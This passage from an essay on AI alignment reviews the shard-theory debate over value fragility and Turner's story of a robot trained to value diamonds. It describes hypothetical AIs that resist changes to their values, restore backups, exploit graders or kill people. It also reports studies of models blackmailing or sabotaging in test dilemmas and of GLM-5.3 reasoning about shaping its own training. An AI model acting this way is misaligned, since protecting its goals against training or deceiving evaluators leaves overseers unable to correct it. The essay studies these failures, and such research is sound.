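Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, thought Turner's complaint applied only to simple, unchanging graders that face an enormous range of plans. A grader could instead compare each plan with a billion graded examples and take a weighted average. Removing a few examples would do little harm, just as removing a few rules does little harm to the candy shard. After talking with Byrnes, Turner attributed much of the disagreement to his own unclear writing. In December 2022 he added a note saying he had meant agents whose main or only aim is the grader's output, not every process that includes a grader.

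The clarification doesn't answer Byrnes's other point. Suppose a programmer wants an AI to make diamonds. If the AI works for a grader's approval, its idea of success may differ from the programmer's because the grader is wrong. If it values diamonds directly, its own concept of a diamond may be wrong. In the second case the AI isn't deceiving anyone, including itself, but the programmer still gets something other than diamonds. Byrnes thought Turner had made the conflict disappear by leaving out the programmer.

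Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, developed this into the most damaging objection. He argued that any capable agent selects its plans strongly for something, so if its values are slightly wrong, it selects strongly for the wrong thing. He asked why the mother should expect to get value-child. She might instead get a boy who values doing challenging things that take hard work, and who enrolls in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. Considering only two or three plans wouldn't make the boy safe either, because some process must have produced them, and if they are any good, that process was selective too.

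Turner replied that arguments about selection were too vague and that Shah should look at how an agent actually makes decisions. Turner pointed out that people love their mothers for years without having the one exactly correct version of that love. Shah answered that the danger was training the wrong shards, not losing a rule from a shard. A trainer might mistake pictures of diamonds for diamonds and reward the AI for producing them. Or the trainer might reward thoughts about pretty, transparent rocks, which did lead to diamonds during training, and end up with an AI that fills the universe with clear quartz. Turner had stressed that shards do the optimizing, and Shah thought this was why the wrong ones are dangerous.

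He made the same comparison in an exchange with Charles Foster, who had given feedback on Turner's essays. A grader-optimizer manipulates its grader if developers fail to make the grader secure, and the other agent competes with people for resources to use for its own ends if developers fail to instill the right values. Turner had answered a similar challenge by separating the two dangers. A child who likes mocha isn't looking for ways to exploit a parent's preference for lattes. An AI that values paperclips would threaten people who value love by taking power from them, not by fooling an evaluation. This distinction is sound, but it doesn't make losing resources any less harmful to people.

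Foster argued that a grader-optimizer still has an extra way to fail. Its developers must both give it the intended aim and build a grader it can't fool, whereas value-child's mother only has to give her child the intended value. Shah agreed but doubted that the difference mattered much, because instilling the right value requires a trainer to judge correctly which plans and thoughts to reinforce. Someone who could do that reliably would already have most of what they need to build a grader that can't be fooled. Foster replied that developers might learn to read a model's reasons for a plan even when the plan was too complicated to judge. Both thought this would help with either kind of agent.

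The two kinds of agent were also hard to distinguish. Turner had sketched a program for an agent that values diamonds. The program repeatedly proposes changes to a plan and keeps each change that raises the predicted number of diamonds. Shah thought this looked like a grader-optimizer. Turner replied that the two agents would come up with different plans, because training would have taught one about making diamonds and the other about getting high ratings, but he admitted that he had no precise definition. In summarizing the disagreement, he guessed that Shah thought both kinds of aim were hard to instill, and said that he himself thought the grader-optimizer's was much harder.

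Turner has the better argument about grader-optimizers, because an agent that wants only a high rating has a reason to look for errors in the rating, and value-child does not. Shah has the better argument about fragility. The candy shard shows that a value can survive the loss of some of its parts, but an AI trained on flawed rewards may acquire a complete and stable value for something else.

Turner made two concessions that bring his view closer to the fragility of value. He wrote that if a superintelligence cared mainly about something irrelevant, such as paperclips, and did not care about people, it would kill them. He also agreed with a commenter who doubted that behavior changes smoothly as shards change. For example, slightly strengthening a candy shard might suddenly make it attractive to kill everyone and take their candy. Turner expected some sudden shifts and called them a key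 source of danger, but he thought many other changes would be harmless, and he wanted research to distinguish the two.

### The argument from extreme optimization

Carlsmith set out the closest thing he had found to a formal argument for fragility. The argument starts with a true measure of value and a slightly wrong one. The two agree fairly well on familiar options, so choosing by the wrong measure usually gives good results. An extreme optimizer searches a far larger range of options, where the agreement may break down. If it does, the option that scores highest on the wrong measure is, on average, no better by the true measure than one picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing.

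The argument applies to value-child as soon as he optimizes hard for something slightly different from what his mother wanted, even if there is no grader and he doesn't fool himself. But it holds only if what he optimizes for and what she wanted stop agreeing, and Carlsmith noted that the argument's defenders have to explain when and why that happens. In the calculation above, the score remains a useful guide among a million ordinary plans and fails only because of the rare plans that score 100.

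Carlsmith also noticed that the argument applies to humans as well as machines. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want only to prevent suffering. They agree about most everyday choices, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept a future of endlessly repeated perfect experiences, which Yudkowsky considers worthless. If small differences in values are always fatal, most people would ruin the future by each other's standards. Defenders of fragility can answer that people would agree if they reflected for long enough, but Carlsmith pointed out that no one had defended this convenient empirical assumption. He expects that many humans would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. If so, something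 must limit the argument for humans, and it might also limit it for some AIs.

In a later essay, *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith proposed a much less demanding standard than values that would remain good under unlimited optimization. Under this standard, an AI's motives can be quite unlike a human's if they lead it to behave safely on every input it actually meets that gives it a chance to go rogue. He acknowledged that an AI with some long-term goal might still find a harmful plan that its other motives don't rule out.

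### Learned errors and partial success

Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, doubted that the classic examples of fragility resemble the errors AI systems would make. In those examples, someone writes a description of a good future and leaves out boredom or consciousness. Grace compared this to describing a face and forgetting to mention nostrils. A system that learns from many examples of faces also makes errors, but its faces usually look very much like faces. She thought values learned from examples of human flourishing might be similarly close to human values, and that even a written description might come close if a hundred people worked on it for a hundred years.

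Pope made a related point on AXRP, where he said he worries most about aspects of human values that nobody knows they need to include. A machine may copy a painting pixel by pixel more accurately than a human copyist, yet the copyist can partly match features of the original that the machine misses altogether. Learning could likewise capture part of a value that no one had thought to write down.

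One commenter objected that a maximizer would find and exploit the errors in its model of human morality. This is a serious problem for Grace's comparison, because generating a typical face is a much easier test than searching all possible images for the one that a model rates as most like a face. Her examples support the idea that learned values can be close to human ones in ordinary cases, but they don't settle whether this holds in extreme cases.

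Grace's other doubt is about how much time people would have to correct mistakes. If an AI takes over suddenly, its errors become permanent. If AI systems gain influence gradually, people can keep modifying them, much as laws and social pressure restrain companies and individuals whose aims differ from everyone else's. The outcome then depends on whether people can correct AI systems faster than those systems gain influence, which is an empirical question that can't be settled by proving that the systems' values are imperfect.

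David Udell, who worked on shard theory in a research training program, went further and argued that alignment can partly succeed. If training gives an AI some shards that care about what humans value and many that care about alien things, Udell expects the shards to bargain as the AI becomes more capable, so that the human ones get a share of what it pursues. Even a small fraction of the universe within an AI's reach would be enormous. On this view, better training increases the share, whereas the fragility thesis holds that almost-right values can be worth almost nothing.

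When asked what would stop the alien shards from eliminating the human ones, Udell answered that only the human shards' success in defending their interests would. He pointed out that people keep many competing values instead of ending up with one. He accepted that people might behave differently if they could understand and rewrite their own minds, but he did not expect them to end up with a single value even then.

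His argument also requires the human shards to be accurate. If an AI devotes one percent of its resources to something humans really value, the result could be a wonderful future on a smaller scale. But if that one percent goes to a version of happiness without boredom or consciousness, Yudkowsky's objection still applies to that share.

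## A robot trained to value diamonds

The bargain Udell hoped for requires an AI to acquire the right shard and keep it after becoming smart enough to rewrite its own values. In 2022, Turner told a story about how a developer could achieve both with ordinary training. In the story, a robot comes to care about diamonds while it is stupid and still cares about them once it is superintelligent.

Turner chose diamonds to avoid the complexity of human values. The training succeeds if the AI makes a lot of diamonds, even if it kills everyone, so nobody has to work out what a good future looks like to judge the result. Turner did not aim for a diamond maximizer, an agent that wants only as many diamonds as possible, which he thought would be extremely hard to train. He thought the equivalent goal for human values is an AI that really helps people but also has other aims. He invented many details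 to make the story concrete, and he expected general AI to come from language models sooner than from a robot like this one.

### From a reflex to a utility function

The robot starts as a large network that has learned to predict images and text. It then learns to move by imitating humans in simulations, some of whom walk toward diamonds because they want them. By the time the developer starts rewarding it for going near a diamond, it already has a concept of one, so a small change to the network can connect seeing a diamond with approaching it. This connection corresponds to the baby's first reflex in the juice case.

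At this point the robot may have learned to approach anything shiny, so the developer swaps the diamond for a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object, and penalizes the robot for approaching. Researchers could also look inside the network and choose scenes in which only its diamond concept separates the right choices from the wrong ones. Turner wanted this training to happen before the robot understood that it was being trained, because it could then approach the right objects just to keep training from changing its other values.

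Nobody in the story defines a diamond exactly. The more strongly an object activates the robot's diamond concept, the more strongly the robot is drawn to it, so the robot steers toward typical diamonds. Turner pointed out that some people come to love diamonds even though their reward circuitry contains no exact definition of one.

The tasks then get harder, from walking across a room to winning at chess and solving real mazes, with a diamond at the end of each. Each task strengthens some skills specific to it, but the diamond shard contributes to every task, so it grows the most. The developer also offers gambles, penalizing the robot for taking two certain diamonds and rewarding it for taking a 50 percent chance of five, which is worth 2.5 diamonds on average. The robot also develops weaker shards for reward, games and human approval, and one for seeking power.

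Throughout, the robot learns to predict what it will observe. Its observations depend on its own choices, so it has to learn about itself. Turner compared the robot to a person who wants pretzels only when a bag is nearby. Someone who didn't know this about themselves would wrongly predict that they could walk past the bag without eating any. The robot learns which shards drive which decisions, and eventually how training changes those shards.

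It then begins to protect its values. If a plan would make it care less about diamonds, the robot predicts that the plan will lead to fewer diamonds and rejects it. It can try out changes on a copy of itself and restore a backup if its values start to drift.

Its shards still conflict. A shard for looking at diamonds might steer the robot to a nearby stone, making it miss a brief chance to acquire 100 distant ones. Getting the distant diamonds first and looking at the nearby one afterward would be better for both that shard and the shard for acquiring diamonds. Turner called the resulting agreement a values handshake, in which the shards settle on one stable utility function that applies in every situation. By then the AI has already killed everyone, and it spends its time making diamonds.

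Turner listed five open questions. He asked whether shard theory describes AI systems at all, how to make sure the network forms a concept of diamonds, and how to make sure a shard forms around that concept. He also asked how the shard could spread and connect to the robot's model of itself, so that other shards don't remove it. His last question was about sudden changes in how the robot understands the world. If the robot discovers that it is a program running across many servers, what counts as being near a diamond may become unclear. Turner thought that experiments on existing networks could address the early stages, but that understanding whether the shard would survive required a better theory. He also expected that a similar account would be harder to give for human values.

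### Soares's objections

Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, doubted that this training would produce a general intelligence. He argued that if every task is about diamonds, the robot never learns to think. If the developer adds tasks that require thinking, the rewards strengthen other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner answered that his tasks already included chess and mazes, and that he didn't mind if some of the robot's values were about understanding the world. Developers have since built very capable agents by adding reinforcement learning to pretrained networks, which weakens Soares's doubt about intelligence. The extra goals are still a concern, because each of them could affect the outcome of the handshake.

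Soares also expected the robot to learn to value proxies, such as glitter, a certain style of cut, or being close to diamonds rather than diamonds existing. Turner agreed that this was one of the main ways his story could fail, though he thought fairly simple measures might prevent it. He asked why the proxies would replace a diamond shard when they could exist alongside it.

One commenter had already suggested that trainers' predictable mistakes could be the reason, since a shard that matched those mistakes would earn more reward than one that tracked diamonds accurately. Turner replied that at this stage the robot has a concept of diamonds but has never seen how its trainers judge it. Pope expected a mixture, in which the robot likes diamonds but prefers polished gems to a plain slab because its trainers think of diamonds as jewels.

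The same commenter found a simpler flaw, which is that a reward for approaching diamonds doesn't reward making them and might even teach the robot to dislike diamonds that are far away. Turner accepted that a developer could add rewards for making diamonds but thought the robot would probably want to make them anyway. He liked the idea of building a swarm of solar collectors around a star, although nobody had rewarded him for building one. An outsider could spot the flaw in the diamond plan and suggest a repair within days of reading it, but a reward meant to teach kindness could contain a similar flaw that nobody notices.

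Soares's third objection applies even if the robot acquires an accurate diamond shard. He argued that an agent's values after reflection depend heavily on how it resolves conflicts among its existing values. For example, most people could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one after another, yet a person can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency might resolve it by deciding to care about people who are out of sight as much as about people in front of them, or by deciding that people in front of them deserve no more concern than people in an abstract scenario.

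The stronger of two feelings doesn't always prevail. Soares described someone who loves mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it, and the unease might prevail once the person thinks it over. Similarly, a diamond shard that dominates during training could still be overridden when the robot reflects.

Turner replied that a robot that chooses plans mainly by how many diamonds they produce would not adopt a utility function that produces few. He considered this a strong argument, but agreed that reflection is sensitive in some ways and called for a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions. He suggested that the love of mockery loses because it directly opposes kindness and other values the person applies more widely. A diamond shard and a staple shard compete only for materials and energy, so they can trade. For example, one kind of comet might be better for making staples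 and another for making diamonds.

A commenter on Soares's post thought the shards closest to the process of reflection would have the advantage. A person who sees ice cream may have a strong urge to eat it, but treats the urge as a fact to plan around rather than as morally important. In the robot, shards for doing science or seeking power might do the planning, and the pull toward diamonds might become an urge of this kind.

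Turner's reply works if the diamond shard is in control when the robot chooses its final goals, which is the point in dispute. He expects this because every task ended with a diamond. But thinking ahead and gaining resources also helped with nearly every task, so the shards for these behaviors would have grown strong for the same reason.

Soares's last objection was that Turner had changed the problem. Researchers at MIRI had asked how to build an AI that definitely optimizes one simple thing, even in unrealistic models with unlimited computing power. They hoped to learn from this how to aim a mind at any target. Soares thought nobody would learn that by training a robot around diamonds and hoping that some of its concern for them survives.

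Turner had not claimed to solve MIRI's problem and thought it was the wrong one to pose. In his view, assuming unlimited computing power leads researchers toward agents that score every possible plan, which have the same weakness as evaluation-child. He also compared his story to the advice to use deep learning for computer vision, which is good advice even though it doesn't explain how the finished network will recognize anything. The comparison leaves out that a vision network that fails can be corrected and retrained, while the AI in Turner's story takes over the world on its first attempt.

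### Missing steps

Charlie Steiner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters* that plans like Turner's depend on choices nobody knows how to make. If the training tasks are too simple, an AI can do well without learning anything about people. If they become hard too quickly, it may learn habits that are better than nothing but wrong. Steiner gave the example of a beginner who plays chess only against a very strong program and, because each captured piece earns a reward, learns to trade pieces but never learns to win.

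The developer also has to decide whom the AI should learn to help, over what period, and how to reward its choices in moral dilemmas. The timing of reflection matters too, because an AI that starts protecting its values too early will lock in simple goals that nobody wanted, while one that starts too late may already have learned to exploit errors in the reward. Steiner thought researchers could begin using simple video games to study how training tasks shape values, but were not ready to study the timing of reflection.

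Turner replied that he had already listed many of these uncertainties. He thought it quite plausible that values form reliably enough for most reasonable choices to work, though nobody could yet be confident of this. Steiner answered that a process is reliable only within some range of choices. Developers who don't understand the process may choose outside that range without realizing it, and each extra choice lowers the odds of success.

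Other critics complained that shard theory doesn't explain how reflexes, such as approaching a nearby diamond, develop into shards that negotiate like rational agents. One wrote that this repeats, inside the agent's head, the old mystery of how simple habits turn into a rational agent. Another said that shard theorists were so eager to reject the picture of a rational maximizer that they ignored how one might emerge from shards. Turner agreed that there was a substantial gap. He said he had burned out before writing about more than the basics, and had turned to experiments such as the maze study.

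### Fragility after the handshake

The gap matters because the handshake produces a utility function, and the fragility claim is about powerful agents with fixed utility functions. Turner accepted that many shard-based agents would become such agents, but argued that they would not choose a function if they could foresee that its results would be absurd. For example, an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds would reject a function that filled the universe with tiny objects that barely count as either. A commenter replied that the shards might choose badly by mistake, or choose a function that suits the AI but not people.

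An illustration of the author's own shows how the second of these could happen even if the AI has an accurate shard for human welfare. Suppose the handshake gives human welfare a weight of 0.1 and some other goal a weight of 0.9. If x is the share of resources that goes to welfare, the AI chooses x to maximize

0.1 f(x) + 0.9 f(1 − x)

where f(x) is the value of spending a share x on a goal. With linear returns, f(x) = x, so moving one unit of resources away from welfare loses 0.1 and gains 0.9. The other goal takes everything. With logarithmic returns, f(x) = ln x, and each doubling of a goal's resources adds the same value. The best split then satisfies 0.1/x = 0.9/(1 − x), which gives x = 0.1, so welfare gets a tenth. Square-root returns fall in between and give welfare about 1.2 percent.

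The same weights can therefore leave people with nothing or with a tenth of the universe. Turner's gambles make the worse case more likely. An agent with square-root returns values two certain diamonds at √2, or about 1.41, and an even chance of five at half of √5, or about 1.12. It prefers the certain diamonds, and the developer penalizes it for that, so the training favors linear returns for diamonds. If the other goal has linear returns and only welfare has logarithmic ones, welfare gets a fixed amount of resources, and its share shrinks toward zero as the AI's total grows.

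The outcome also depends on the form of the handshake. If the welfare shard can block any agreement that leaves it with nothing, the shards might maximize a weighted product, x^0.1 × (1 − x)^0.9, instead of a weighted sum. Welfare then gets a tenth even with linear returns. Udell's hope of a fair bargain depends on an agreement like this, but shard theory doesn't yet predict which kind shards would reach.

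### Whether trained values spread and last

No one has trained Turner's robot, but work on language models is relevant to some steps of the story. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested ways to stop Anthropic's models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, where a model acting on its own could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations, which reduced misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, misbehavior fell to about 3 percent, and to about 1 percent with more such examples.

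A different set of examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice, worked equally well with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The resulting model also did best on a broader audit of misaligned behavior, whereas training directly on the dilemmas had improved the test score without helping as much elsewhere. In another experiment, documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about AIs behaving well, reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. The improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning.

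This is good evidence that training can shape behavior in situations very unlike the training examples, as Turner's story requires. It is less encouraging about his method, because rewarding a robot for approaching diamonds is more like training on examples of the right action, which generalizes poorly, than like teaching the reasons for it. Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. A shard theorist would expect good behavior to depend on context, but a developer would want it to hold under any name.

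The experiments provide little evidence about reflection, since none of the models could rewrite its own values. Evidence on how long such gains last is also limited. When Anthropic had automated researchers look for fixes for ten alignment failures, it did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

A model that reasons about its own training would be closer to the robot's later stages. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports such reasoning in a language model from China. Højmark and Newman, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, found it in transcripts of standard tests that did not mention training. The model occasionally reasoned that a bad action now might be reinforced and become more likely later, and it took this into account when deciding what to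 do. It appeared to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted.

So at least one existing model sometimes considers how training will change its behavior before it acts, as Turner predicted. The transcripts don't show that this preserved any value, or that the model's goals would survive if they conflicted with each other. The same reasoning could help a scheming model protect a bad goal.

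The finding also creates a problem for the start of the diamond story, where the robot must not know it is in training while the developer teaches it to tell diamonds from sapphires. A pretrained network may already know about AI training, just as it may know about reward. Højmark and Newman guess that GLM-5.3's reasoning grew out of reward-seeking and reasoning about graders during reinforcement learning. If they are right, a model can start thinking about how to protect its goals while those goals are still largely about reward, which is the kind of early lock-in Steiner warned about.
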